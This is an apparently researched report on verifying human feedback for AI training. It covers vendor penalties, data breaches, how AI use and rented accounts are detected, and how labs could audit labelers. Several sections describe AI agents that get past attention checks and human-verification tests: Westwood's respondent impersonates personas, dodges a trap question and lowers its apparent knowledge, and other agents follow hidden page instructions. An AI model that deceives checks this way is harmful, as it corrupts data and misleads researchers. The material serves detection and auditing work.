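Mercor's penalties range from reducing or reversing pay for the affected work to suspension from the platform. Mercor's *Project Offboarding* lists misusing AI among the violations that can lead the company to withhold payment. Contractors can dispute a background check with the company that ran it. Mercor describes no comparable appeal for someone it accuses of using AI, although its support staff may reconsider a case.

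iMerit's *AI Training & Integrity* provides a contrast. That vendor removes people from a project when it finds plagiarism or AI use in its selection process, but lets them appeal with further information and promises to review every appeal carefully. Remotasks' *Community Guidelines* promise advance notice of changes to accounts "when feasible", with an exception for violations and security risks. The exception covers most of the cases in which a worker would want a warning.

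Workers' complaints suggest that some removals are abrupt. In *Stop Outlier AI/Scale AI from withholding earned wages from contractors*, a petition for clear written explanations and a fair appeal process, one contractor writes that Outlier closed their account overnight and never paid the $170 they had earned. In *Deactivated without warning after being invited to a better project* (Glassdoor, 2026), an anonymous editor of AI-written text reports receiving full marks in a quality review and an invitation to a more advanced project. The editor says Outlier then deactivated their account for four alleged violations, including lip-syncing, which sounds more like an offence in a video check than in text editing. Neither story can be independently confirmed, but Scale AI's own records include mistaken bans.

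### Blocked countries

Vendors give different reasons for refusing people in certain countries. Outlier's guidelines bar anyone in a country under American export restrictions, and list Ukraine, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. Mercor lists more than 80 countries and territories, including Kenya, Pakistan, Venezuela and Ukraine, but not Nigeria.

Mercor attributes its list to "operational and payment-processing limitations". Payment alone probably doesn't explain the list, since an older version of Mercor's *Supported Countries* listed Kenya and Pakistan as places where it could pay people. Mercor's payment arrangements may have changed, or it may have had other operational problems there. Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela also appear in Scale AI's internal memos on countries to exclude, but that doesn't show that fraud was Mercor's reason.

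Scale AI's internal documents link its blocks more clearly to cheating. When Remotasks left Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan, a spokesperson cited "enhanced security protocols", according to Gold's summary of Rest of World's report. Many workers found out only when they tried to log in, and the company blamed this on an administrative error.

Blocking a whole country is easy but imprecise. If a country has 5,000 accounts and a fifth are fraudulent, closing them all shuts out 4,000 honest people. The people behind the other 1,000 accounts are the most likely to return through a proxy.

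These rules mostly concern where people live, not their nationality, but nationality can still matter in practice. A contributor who moves to another country must show Outlier a valid document issued by that country. A Kenyan student in Germany may have only a Kenyan passport until she gets a German residence permit. Until then, she could report her location truthfully but be unable to prove it in the way Outlier asks.

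### What do labs disclose?

Labs' papers describe some of the checks on the people who supplied their data, such as the screening test for InstructGPT's labelers and the vendors' measures against AI use by HelpSteer3-Preference's annotators. These details help a reader judge the data, but they don't establish that the person who passed a check was the one who later did the work.

Labs may know more than they publish. Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023) allows the company to share personal information with clients to demonstrate that it confirmed a worker's identity "before undertaking any Tasks". A lab could therefore ask for proof, although the policy doesn't show that any lab has. The proof would cover only the initial check, so a client could receive a valid record for an account that its owner has since rented out.

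Some workers hold their accounts through another company, with the permission of everyone involved. Outlier lets business partners set up accounts for workers, and the partner's administrator may be able to access those accounts and control the information in them. CrowdGen allows subcontracting if it approves the arrangement beforehand. A lab that wants to know who did the work may then have to ask a company it has never dealt with.

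A lab that publishes nothing about vetting may still do a lot of it. Its contracts with vendors may be confidential, and publishing the details of its checks would help people evade them. Similarly, Mercor's long list of published rules doesn't show that it is stricter than Surge AI or any other competitor. But outsiders can't assess unpublished checks, so a lack of published information isn't evidence of good vetting either.

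### What vetting costs contractors

Monitoring software can record more than work. Mercor says that Insightful doesn't access personal files or applications as long as the contractor keeps them closed while the timer runs, but a screenshot could still include a private message that arrives during that time. Someone renting an account has less to lose from monitoring than the account's owner, because the name, face and documents on file are the owner's.

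Vendors haven't always protected the data they collect. In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI had left project files and information about thousands of contractors in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) describes spreadsheets that listed workers' personal email addresses beside labels such as "high quality" and "cheating". One file was called "Good and Bad Folks", and other documents named people whom Scale AI had banned by mistake. Outsiders could also edit some of the files. Scale AI said that it was investigating and had disabled public sharing.

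Mercor confirmed a larger security failure in the spring of 2026 (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2 April 2026). The attackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected (Alger, *AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic*, 2026).

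What they took is less certain. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have four terabytes of data, including candidates' profiles and videos of their interviews with Mercor's AI. Mercor hadn't confirmed the scope of the theft when Hackread's *AI Firm Mercor Confirms Breach as Hackers Claim 4TB of Stolen Data* appeared. A legal complaint, summarised in the law firm Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, alleges the theft of 211 gigabytes of candidate records, some with Social Security numbers, about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents, and 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data. These figures add up to roughly the four terabytes that Lapsus$ claimed, but that is weak confirmation, because the complaint relies on public reporting and may repeat the hackers' own numbers.

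Bindley (2026, in *USA*) reported for the Wall Street Journal that workers have since sued Mercor for both collecting and exposing their data. If the complaint is right about the recordings and documents, the thieves have much of what an impostor needs: a real person's name, identity document, face and voice. Persona requires a physical document and a new video, which should still stop crude attempts to reuse the stolen material. A more skilled impostor could use the recordings to fake the video, and the contractors can't change their faces as they could a stolen password.

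## How well can AI use and shared accounts be detected?

Existing checks catch a lot of careless AI use, such as a chatbot's answer pasted in unchanged, and many of the AI agents that complete surveys on their own. They do much worse against a person who consults a chatbot and types out the result. Shared accounts are hard to detect because a competent person on a borrowed account produces ordinary human work. Most published tests use online surveys, so they show what each method can do but not how well any vendor's system performs.

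### Recognising AI-written text

A text classifier estimates how likely it is that an AI wrote a passage. Some classifiers learn from labelled examples of human and AI writing. Others measure how predictable the words are, since language models tend to choose likelier words than people do. Both kinds need enough text to find a pattern, and a worker's one-sentence reason for a rating doesn't provide much.

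Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) tested six detectors in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*. They used ASURRE, a benchmark based on three surveys that people had answered before chatbots were common. They had AI models polish people's answers, write new ones from the question alone, and complete whole surveys while imitating a particular respondent. A detector's score is the chance that it rates a random AI response as more suspicious than a random human one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

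The better detectors scored 0.79 to 0.93 on answers written from the question alone, but none scored above 0.74 on polished answers. Most scored between 0.50 and 0.65 against agents that imitated a particular person. Asking a language model which answers were artificial worked no better than guessing. One trained classifier averaged about 0.28 on a survey of PhD students, so it usually rated the human answers as more artificial.

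The agents were easier to recognise from their behaviour across a whole survey. They answered more of the optional questions than people did, and their answers varied less in length. On one survey, agents typically filled in ten text boxes, compared with two for people. A method that combined four such patterns raised the average score for detecting agents from 0.61 to 0.75.

Most agents would still have gone undetected. When at most 5% of honest respondents could be wrongly flagged, the new method caught 27.7% of agents, compared with 12.0% for the best text detectors. At a 1% limit, the figures were 15.5% and 4.5%. The new method also needs several written answers from each person, and its score fell to 0.655 when Wang and colleagues removed half the text questions. Contractors who write dozens of explanations would supply plenty of text, but if they used a chatbot for only a few, the rest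 would show normal human habits.

### Typing, pasting and timing

A web page can record when a worker types, pastes or switches to another window. If 600 characters appear after five key presses, the worker didn't type them there. In their first experiment on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues compared these records with the results of a text classifier that had no access to them. The classifier attributed 55% of summaries to AI when the worker had copied text, and 9% when they hadn't. The results support both methods, but copying alone is weak evidence of AI use, since the classifier judged 45% of the summaries by workers who copied text to be human-written.

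Prolific offers researchers a check that looks for 15 behaviours, including pasting and switching tabs. Prolific warns that the check will unfairly flag people whose task requires outside sources, as many feedback tasks do. A contractor writing a rubric about tax law, for example, would almost certainly need to look up the law. Typing records also can't show where the words came from, so text that someone retypes from another screen looks much like text they composed.

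Speed is another common sign of AI use, although some AI agents are slow. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues had nine agents complete the same survey 40 times each (*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, 2026). The researchers paid human participants for about five minutes' work, and six of the agents typically took longer than that.

More elaborate timing patterns can mislead too. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* describes a group of researchers who thought the response times in one of their Prolific studies showed signs of bots. Another researcher, Chetverikov, then showed that these patterns weren't enough to establish that any bots were present, and the group accepted this.

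### Questions that people and agents answer differently

An attention check is a simple instruction, such as "choose the option furthest to the left", that catches people who aren't reading. It rarely catches modern AI agents, because they read everything. In *A Framework for Detecting AI Agents in Online Research*, ordinary attention checks caught 2.3% of 526 agents. Questions designed to exploit the weaknesses of models that process images caught 97.1% and wrongly flagged 4.1% of 1,007 people.

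A check can also use video. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) compared online participants with AI agents and with people in a laboratory. In one check, described on the team's *data quality hub*, respondents watch a short clip and type the four numbers that appear in it. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) reports that 98% of Prolific participants passed, compared with 17% of agents over 240 runs. This kind of video check does not verify the worker's identity, so someone who has rented the account can also pass.

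Three checks together would have caught all 360 runs of the nine agents that Rilla and colleagues tested, though no single check caught every agent. Google's reCAPTCHA, a service that estimates whether a visitor is human, flagged two of the commercial agents on every run. Paste records exposed two others every time. The remaining five, which used free software to control the browser, always followed an instruction on the page that was hidden from people.

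That perfect result is less useful than it sounds because the checks were chosen after seeing which agents failed them. Honest people would also fail some of these checks. In an earlier pilot by Rilla's group, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste something, and a blind person's screen reader may read out hidden text. The agents ran in January and February 2026 on models that are now well behind the best, so newer agents may fail different checks or none.

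All these questions are meant to catch AI agents that work alone. A person who uses a chatbot for the difficult parts can watch the video and answer the trick questions without help.

### The dispute over Westwood's automated respondent

Much of this research responds to a November 2025 experiment. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. Each time, the program took on an invented person's age, education and income, and it stored its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. When a question told humans to type 17 and AI models to type the first five digits of pi, the program always typed 17.

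The program also adjusted how much it appeared to know to suit the person it was imitating. When asked for the capitals of American states, it got 95.5% right as someone with a postgraduate degree and 30% as someone who hadn't finished high school. Its overall rate of 74.8% was still unrealistically high for ordinary respondents, which Westwood acknowledges could help researchers detect such a program. Westwood concludes from results like these that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a person, and also acknowledges that nobody has precisely measured how common AI fraud is.

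Rothschild and colleagues replied that passing the checks in one survey doesn't show that an agent could last on a managed platform. Prolific and its competitor CloudResearch follow each account across many studies and look for signs of coordinated activity, so an agent would need a convincing account history as well as convincing answers. They also object that Westwood withheld the program's code, so nobody can reproduce the central result. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. Two of the five authors have ties to Prolific, which sells the kind of protection they describe.

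In Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Prolific challenged Westwood to run the program against its checks. According to the article, Prolific's own check is 100% accurate, and CloudResearch reported catching every agent and correctly identifying more than 99% of people. Westwood had turned down an invitation to work on Prolific's study of how common agents are, and told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the outcome and that outsiders couldn't verify its claims without access to its tool.

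Each side is therefore withholding what the other would need to test its claim. Both have good reason to, since publishing either the program or the detector could help people cheat, but outsiders then have to rely on the word of interested parties. CloudResearch is promoting a $50,000 challenge for AI agents, which may produce better evidence.

Agents can pass many standard checks, but they still appear to be rare on most research platforms. They may become more common, because they are getting cheaper and easier to set up. Three of Rilla and colleagues' nine agents cost nothing beyond electricity for someone who already had a powerful enough computer. Four of the other six cost 50 cents or more per survey, a large part of the £0.75 that human participants earned.

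The argument about account histories is also less reassuring for a lab than for a survey researcher. It applies to an agent that has to open an account and build a record by itself. A contractor who has passed every check and built a convincing record through months of honest work can then hand the tasks to an agent.

### How often is an accusation right?

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags if few of them are cheating. Suppose it catches 90% of AI-made work and wrongly flags 2% of honest work. The share of its accusations that are correct is:

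0.9p / (0.9p + 0.02(1 − p))

Here p is the share of all work that is AI-made. The table applies the formula to 10,000 tasks.

| AI-made share of tasks | AI-made tasks flagged | Honest tasks flagged | Accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 30% | 2,700 | 140 | 95% |

The detector is the same in every row, but on a project where 1% of the work is AI-made, more than two thirds of the accusations are false. A lab therefore can't judge a detector by the accuracy its vendor advertises unless it also has an estimate of how common AI use is.

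The methods with the best results in real tests would also flag mostly humans if AI agents were rare. If 1% of respondents were agents, only about 30% of those who failed the video check would be agents, and only 19% of those caught by the image questions. ASURRE's behavioural method would do worse. Even if 10% of respondents were agents, only about 38% of those it flagged would be agents if the lab accepted a 5% false positive rate.

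False positives also build up over time. If each honest task has a 2% chance of being flagged, a worker who does 100 of them has an 87% chance of at least one false positive. A vendor that removed people after a single flag would eventually lose most of its honest workers.

Counting flags over many tasks makes more sense, and Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining evidence about each worker this way. The heaviest ChatGPT users in their sample got help on 5 or 6% of their submissions. Over 100 tasks, the detector in the table would flag such a person about seven times and an honest one about twice. If the vendor investigated everyone with at least seven flags, that group would include about half of the heavy users and fewer than 1% of the honest workers. This works only if the detector's mistakes are independent. If it mistakes someone's natural style for a chatbot's, it will keep flagging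 that person, and the count will make the evidence against them look stronger than it is.

### What researchers do in practice

People who build datasets mostly rely on much rougher signs. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers said they had seen AI-written answers from online workers. Of these, 28 mentioned a writing style that seemed like AI, and 28 mentioned unusually fast work. Fourteen had noticed very similar answers from different workers, and 14 had found chatbot-style formatting. Nine knew because the worker had told them, and only five had used an automated detector.

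These signs are largely subjective, but many researchers acted on them. Twenty-five of the 44 excluded the suspicious answers, 17 rejected submissions and 17 blocked workers. Thirteen took no action. Six left the answers in the dataset without any special treatment, so anyone who trains a model on that data may be using AI-written text without knowing it.

The survey also suggests that some researchers miss AI use. Of those with more than five years' experience collecting such data, 60% had noticed it, compared with 44% overall. Experienced researchers may be better at spotting it, but they have probably also run more studies.

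### Can a request or an obstacle prevent it?

Because accusations are often unreliable, a vendor may do better to discourage AI use. Thirty-one of the 44 researchers had expected AI use and taken precautions. Most of them had warned workers about AI, and ten had disabled copying and pasting.

In July 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues tested two measures against AI use by repeating their summarising task on Prolific with 720 workers, randomly split into nine groups. They asked some groups not to use AI, put an obstacle in the way of some, and did both with others. The obstacle was either banning copying and pasting or showing the text as an image.

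Combining a direct request not to use AI with an obstacle to using it roughly halved AI use, as estimated by the classifier. The estimate was 27.6% with neither, 24.0% with only the request, and 24.1% with only copy and paste disabled. It was 15.8% with both, and 15.9% with the request and a picture. Asking workers to summarise in their own words, without mentioning a ban, made no clear difference. Each group had only about 80 people, so the smaller differences could be chance.

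The measures had drawbacks. Among summaries that looked human, a direct request reduced the share of essential keywords by 6.2%. It isn't clear why, although some workers may have been using AI in ways the classifier missed. Disabling paste also removes one of the best clues to who is still using a chatbot. Admissions can't replace that clue, since only 11 of the 31 workers who left strong evidence of AI use, such as finishing impossibly fast, admitted it.

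Chatbots can now read text in a picture, so that obstacle is probably much less effective than it was in 2023. Contractors have already received a stronger request than the one in this experiment, since they can lose the job for breaking a vendor's AI rules. A reminder on each task might still help and would be easy to add.

### Who is using the account?

Checks for shared accounts use data about the connection and the computer rather than the work. The *data quality hub* lists checks for two accounts with the same internet address, five or more at the same map coordinates, and connections from outside the expected country. A device fingerprint combines details of a browser and computer into a profile that stays much the same when the internet address changes, so it can reveal when one computer is used for several accounts.

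These checks are better at finding one person with many accounts than one person with a single rented account, because a renter who uses one computer for one account shares nothing with other accounts. Honest people often share an internet connection, for example if they are married or live in the same student residence, so a match is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove fraud.

A vendor can also draw the wrong conclusion from the same data. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Leib Litman investigated survey responses that appeared to come from bots and traced them to people in other countries who spoke little English. He also found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker IDs for sale. A better bot detector wouldn't have helped, because people had written the responses. Arbel and Hoffman report that almost no Prolific participants in Celebi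 and colleagues' study connected from the kind of server address AI agents typically use. That is good evidence against crude automation, but it is little help in assessing people who use an ordinary home internet connection.

A surprise identity check is a more direct test. Prolific's *Product Updates* describes live video checks that appear without warning and give participants one hour to respond. Those who fail are suspended immediately, and those who miss the deadline must repeat the sign-up process. The short deadline could catch people who rent accounts as well as those who buy them, unless the owner is nearby. A woman working on her brother's account, for example, could call him into the room. An honest contractor who is asleep or on a bus might also miss the deadline, though signing up again is a milder penalty than a ban.

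None of the experiments with agents included people who had deliberately taken over someone else's account, so there is no detection rate for account rental to compare with the 97% or 100% reported for agents.

### When the answer is only a click

AI use is hardest to detect in preference labels, because a contractor may only choose A or B, which leaves no text to classify and nothing to paste. Prolific's bot check works on fixed-choice questions, but it looks for agents, not people who follow a chatbot's opinion when they choose.

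Human-written comments can give false reassurance that participants answered multiple-choice questions without AI. Arbel and Hoffman asked people on Prolific to predict a hidden clause in a contract by choosing from four options. They then ran a text classifier on all 456 comments participants had left, and it rated every one as human-written. But the comments were optional, and someone who used a chatbot to choose an answer had no need to use it to comment on the survey.

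The choices themselves are more informative about the group. On one contract, participants chose the right answer 32% of the time, while the leading AI models were right more than 90% of the time. If participants working without AI averaged at least 25%, the score expected from random guessing, then no more than about 11% of participants could have been copying a model that accurate. The limit would be higher if they used a weaker chatbot, or if a tempting wrong answer led people working without AI to score below 25%. The calculation also can't show which participants used AI.

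Test items, which are tasks with known answers mixed into ordinary work, catch people who click at random, but a contractor using a good chatbot may pass more of them than an honest colleague. Shared mistakes are better evidence of AI use. The models Arbel and Hoffman tested did notably badly on one question, a follow-up about the price of some unsold bottles. In the 84 runs that got the main question right, none chose the correct answer to the follow-up, and 81 chose the same wrong one. People did much better on it. If several contractors repeatedly make a mistake that is common among models and rare among people, they may well be using a chatbot. A lab would need many such questions and would have to replace them as models improve.

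A lab could also look for accounts that agree with each other unusually often, but when tasks are assigned in the ordinary way, two accounts rarely label enough of the same items to compare. If 300 contractors label 10,000 comparisons and each comparison goes to three of them at random, two given contractors will share fewer than one item on average. For this check, the lab would have to give everyone some of the same tasks.

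The lab would then have nearly 45,000 pairs of accounts to examine. A test that wrongly flagged one honest pair in 1,000 would still produce about 45 false alarms. These would mostly be scattered, whereas 40 accounts controlled by one person would form a cluster of 780 linked pairs. Such a cluster is hard to explain by chance, but 40 separate people following the same chatbot could also produce it. The lab would need device records or identity checks to tell whether the accounts belonged to one person or many.

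## What would a good audit of human feedback involve?

To know whether it can trust its human feedback, a lab has to find out who did the work, whose judgement it contains, and whether it is any good. A test item can only check the last of these. If the answer from a contractor's account is the safer of two drug doses, the lab learns that the answer was right, but not whether it came from the account's owner, a pharmacist who rents the account, or a chatbot.

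No lab has published an audit that covers all three questions. A lab could commission one that combines the checks below, but researchers have tested only some of them.

| Check | Who did the work? | Whose judgement was it? | Was it good? | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden test items | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes, with 90 people on Prolific |
| Repeated items | No | No | Partly, by exposing random clicks | In calculations based on real preference data |
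| Comparison with colleagues and a chatbot | No | Yes, if the contractor simply copies | Partly | On real labels with simulated cheats |
| Relabelling under supervision | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unannounced conversation about past work | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Search for shared devices and payment routes | Partly | No | No | Not for account rental |
| Retraining without suspect workers | No | No | Shows the effect on the model | Not with suspected cheats |

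### Test items and repeated items

A hidden test item must look like ordinary work and have an answer that careful people agree on. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) found such items by choosing the comparisons where a reward model was most certain which answer people would prefer. They looked at the most certain tenth of comparisons in each of six public datasets, and in most of the datasets the model's choice matched the human label more than 90% of the time.

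The researchers then tried these realistic items on Prolific alongside obvious ones, which told people which option to select. Mistakes on the realistic items predicted poor work elsewhere better than mistakes on the obvious ones did. The researchers recommend using a few dozen to a hundred items, because workers can get around a small set more easily.

Items that are easy for a reward model are probably easy for a chatbot too, so to catch undisclosed AI use, the lab would also need some items that people get right and chatbots get wrong.

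Repeated items don't need a known answer. The lab shows a contractor the same comparison twice, some time apart, and checks whether the choice stays the same. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares this with the usual method, in which an expert labels some of the same items. In its model, a contractor answers a share η (eta) of tasks carefully and flips a coin on the rest. The chances of agreement are:

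agreement with an expert = (1 + cη) / 2

agreement with oneself = (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

Here c measures how closely the expert's preferences match the contractor's, and is 1 when both always prefer the same answer. δ (delta) is the chance that even a careful contractor has no settled opinion and answers at random the second time.

On comparisons where 80% of people prefer the same answer, two careful people agree only 68% of the time. A contractor who flips a coin on a fifth of the tasks still agrees with a careful expert 64% of the time. But if careful contractors repeat their own choices 99% of the time, this contractor does so only 89% of the time. To tell this contractor from a careful one with a 5% risk of error either way, a lab would need about 1,900 expert checks or 60 repeated items.

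The paper estimates that an audit would need 100 to 500 expert checks per contractor on three of four real datasets. This assumes an ideal test that takes into account what share of people prefer each answer. Even with such a test, if a contractor produces 1,000 labels a week, the lab might do better to have the experts label the data instead.

The 99% figure is optimistic. Ghafouri and colleagues found that when one person rated two requests with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 17% of cases. If careful people repeated their choices only 85% of the time, the lab would need about 330 repeated items per contractor.

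A bigger limitation is that the model treats all careless work as random, but a contractor who copies a chatbot's answers can look very consistent. So can someone who always clicks the first answer, unless the lab swaps the order of the answers when it repeats the question.

### Whose judgement was it?

When contractors only click on answers, a lab can measure how much their answers have in common beyond what a chatbot would have supplied. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a score for this in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. The lab has a chatbot answer the questions, then groups the questions by the chatbot's answer. Within each group, it calculates how often a contractor and a colleague agree on the same question, and subtracts how often the contractor's answer to one question matches the colleague's answer to a different one.

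For example, suppose that among the comparisons on which the chatbot chose A, 90% of people choose A on half and 90% choose B on the other half. Two honest people will agree on the same question 82% of the time, and their answers to different questions will match 50% of the time, so their score is the difference, 0.32. A contractor who copies the chatbot will always answer A on these comparisons and match an honest colleague 50% of the time, whether the questions are the same or different, so the score is 0.

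The researchers checked the method's assumptions on two sets of subjective labels with five language models. The weaker assumption, which is enough to catch people who copy a chatbot or answer at random, held when the lab used the same model as the cheats. In tests with simulated cheats, the method was more reliable than the alternatives. It may fail against someone who forms an opinion and then blends it with the chatbot's. An honest contractor with unusual tastes could also score low, so a low score is only a reason to investigate further.

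A more direct check would be to have contractors redo a random sample of their past tasks on a supervised video call, with no other device within reach. Nobody appears to have tested this on feedback workers. If someone normally repeats 90% of their choices but matches only 60% of the account's earlier ones, another person or a chatbot may have made them, though the contractor may also have been careless the first time or nervous on the call. Fifty comparisons would be enough to reveal a gap that large, but not a gap of five points.

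### Who did the work?

An auditor could also call a contractor without warning and ask about a few recent submissions. The owner of a rented account can pick up a phone and pass a face check, but would struggle to explain why a rubric someone else wrote last week penalises a missing tax form. These calls would work for rubrics, demonstrations and red-teaming, but not for preference labels, because few honest workers could explain a single choice out of a thousand.

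This proposal is also untested, and it could be unfair to people who are shy or have a poor connection. To limit that risk, the auditor could call some randomly chosen contractors as well as the suspects, without telling the interviewer who is a suspect. Contractors would also need a choice of times, since many have other jobs.

Payment records, like device records, can link accounts to each other. If 40 accounts send their earnings to one digital wallet, that calls for an explanation. A single rented account may leave no such trace. If a lab buys from two vendors and both cooperate, its auditor could compare coded versions of their payment and device records to find people who work for both under different names.

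### Retraining without the suspects

A lab could test whether suspect labels have changed a reward model by training it twice, once with those labels and once without. Any change to the data will alter the model slightly, so the lab should also train several versions that each leave out the same number of labels from randomly chosen contractors. If, for example, the model's preference for long answers falls much further when the suspect labels are removed than when the random ones are, the suspect labels were probably increasing that preference.

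The comparison works better for groups than for individuals. *How Humans Help LLMs* points out that labs pool many people's labels and often add AI-generated data, so one person's effect on the final model is nearly impossible to isolate.

Even a large change wouldn't prove fraud, because removing people who were merely inconsistent also changed many verdicts in Ghafouri and colleagues' data. If nothing changed, the work could still be harmful, since routine tests can miss a backdoor.

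### How many checks are enough?

If a share p of submissions is bad, the chance that n random checks all miss the problem is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad submission, that figure has to be 5% or less, so the number of checks is:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

| Share that is bad | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every bad submission they check. If the auditor spots only half of them, a problem that affects 1% of submissions takes 598 checks to find.

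The same formula works for people. If 5% of contractors are heavy AI users, a random group of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. To catch that person, an auditor would have to check 50 to 60 submissions from each contractor, because the heaviest ChatGPT users in Sehgal and colleagues' sample used it on only 5 or 6% of their submissions. For 59 people, that comes to about 3,000 submissions or more.

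A lab that only wants to know whether there is any AI use should therefore spread its checks over the whole workforce. If an auditor instead takes 30 submissions from each of just ten contractors, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten is a heavy user, and then all 300 checks will miss the problem.

Auditing workers rather than single submissions is worthwhile when the lab wants to fix the problem. If 1% of submissions are bad, a sample of 299 contains about three bad ones, and deleting them changes almost nothing. But when a few people produce most of the AI-assisted work, as on Prolific, identifying one of them lets the lab examine everything that person submitted. Repeated items, supervised relabelling and conversations also reveal more about a person than about a single submission.

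Sehgal and colleagues note that workers who use ChatGPT are hard to identify in advance. Only 13.5% of the workers in their sample had used it on at least 2% of their submissions. A lab could start with cheap checks on everyone, then audit in depth the workers with the most warning signs, along with a random group for comparison.

Finding one case doesn't reveal how common the problem is. If an auditor checks 299 random submissions and finds one bad one, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.01% and 1.9%. An auditor who stops at the first case, or checks only suspicious accounts, knows even less about the rate. To estimate a rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, a lab would need roughly 1,800 random checks and would have to allow for false positives.

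### Paying for careful work

A lab that can measure how carefully its contractors work can also reward them for it. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares a bonus for everyone who passes a threshold with pay that rises steadily with the share of checks passed. It measures how far each scheme falls short of what the lab would gain if it could see contractors' effort directly. With n checks per contractor, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for the steadily rising pay, and no payment scheme can beat the 1/n rate.

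By these formulas, going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the shortfall to about 44% of its earlier size with the bonus and 25% with steady pay. The shortfall shrinks less with the bonus because contractors can ease off until they are only just likely to earn it.

The results assume that contractors dislike risk, understand the scheme and choose whatever effort suits them best, and that the lab can predict their choice. The numerical tests used real preference data but made-up figures for how people value money and effort, so they don't show how actual contractors would respond.

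Newer work suggests that paying contractors for accuracy becomes very expensive when they can use a good AI model. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, consider people who check an AI's suggestions, where effort matters only if the suggestion is wrong. Suppose a worker values the effort of carefully checking one task at 10 cents. If the AI is wrong on 10% of tasks, the reward for a correct answer must be at least $1 to make checking worthwhile. If it is wrong on 1%, the reward must be at least $10.

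The researchers prove that no payment rule based only on accuracy avoids this problem. The result covers bonuses for passing test items and for agreeing with colleagues. Some rules are cheaper than others, but under all of them the required pay grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

One proposal is to plant wrong AI suggestions in a small share of tasks and pay a bonus to people who correct them. With a planted error in 5% of tasks and a $2 bonus, careful checking earns an average of 10 cents per task, however good the AI is. Combined with a method for choosing which tasks to send to people, this cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% in simulations with election data and about 70% in simulations with protein data.

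No one has tried the scheme on real workers. It also works best if the lab supplies the AI. If contractors secretly use a chatbot, the lab can't plant errors in it and would have to find tasks that the chatbot gets wrong, which could make the data less representative. Payment schemes can have other drawbacks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a trade-off between discouraging people from misreporting their preferences and the quality of the final model.

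### Removing the reasons to cheat

A lab could instead make honest work easier. It could start with longer time limits, since many data workers say they have too little time to be accurate. Higher pay is less certain to help, because AI use on Prolific was more common in better-paid studies, even after Sehgal and colleagues adjusted for the length of the studies. It might still help if it makes contractors want to keep their jobs. A lab could test both ideas by giving randomly chosen contractors more time or more money, then comparing the groups' results in supervised relabelling.

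Opening projects to people in countries that vendors now exclude would remove one reason to rent an account. If a renter in Nairobi keeps $8 of an American rate of $20 an hour, hiring the same person openly at $12 would save the lab $8 an hour and give the worker $4 more, before the vendor's fees. Nobody has tested whether this would reduce account rental. Payment problems or export rules would still keep some people out, and it wouldn't help with tasks that depend on nationality.

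Another option is to allow AI help under clear rules. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes preference data whose annotators could use search engines and chatbots. They had to use a search engine to check facts and an AI model to run and test code. They were not allowed to rely entirely on AI, and they remained responsible for the final judgement. The researchers still call the results human annotation.

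These labels served as a trusted set for testing reward models and guiding the AI judges that labelled far more data. The largest resulting reward model, with 8 billion parameters, beat all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks. Tests that varied the process gave evidence that the human labels and the rules for making them were useful. These results are encouraging for permitted AI help, but they don't show whether the labels were better or worse than labels from people working without AI.

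A lab that lets contractors use AI could provide the chatbot and log every exchange. The lab would then know which model contributed to which labels, and could measure how often each contractor accepted the chatbot's choice. It could also ask contractors to record their own choice before they see the chatbot's.

A log can't prove that a contractor used no other chatbot. Someone could consult one on a phone, enter its verdict as their own first choice, and leave a record that looks normal. The log also can't show who was at the keyboard, or whether a person who accepted the AI's answer had thought about it first.

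### Who should carry out the audit?

Vendors hold most of the records but have little to gain from finding fraud. A vendor that reports 500 false accounts may have to refund its client, replace the data and explain how the accounts passed its checks. The lab has more reason to want to find out about fraud, though it may prefer not to publish what it learns if it has already released a model trained on the data.

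The lab could reduce this conflict by choosing an outside auditor and paying a fixed fee, whatever the auditor finds. The auditor, not the vendor, should pick the sample. The auditor also should not sell detection software, since a firm that does would gain from finding a lot of fraud.

Another proposal is for the lab to test the auditor as well. With the vendor's agreement, the lab could recruit some contractors to use a chatbot on certain tasks, or to hand their accounts to someone else for a week. It would have to keep the planted answers out of its training data. If the auditor finds 10 of 40 planted cases, the detection rate is about 25%, and 20 confirmed real cases might mean there are about 80 in total. Real cheats may be better or worse at hiding than volunteers, so this would be a rough guide, but labs currently have no estimate of how often a check catches account rental.

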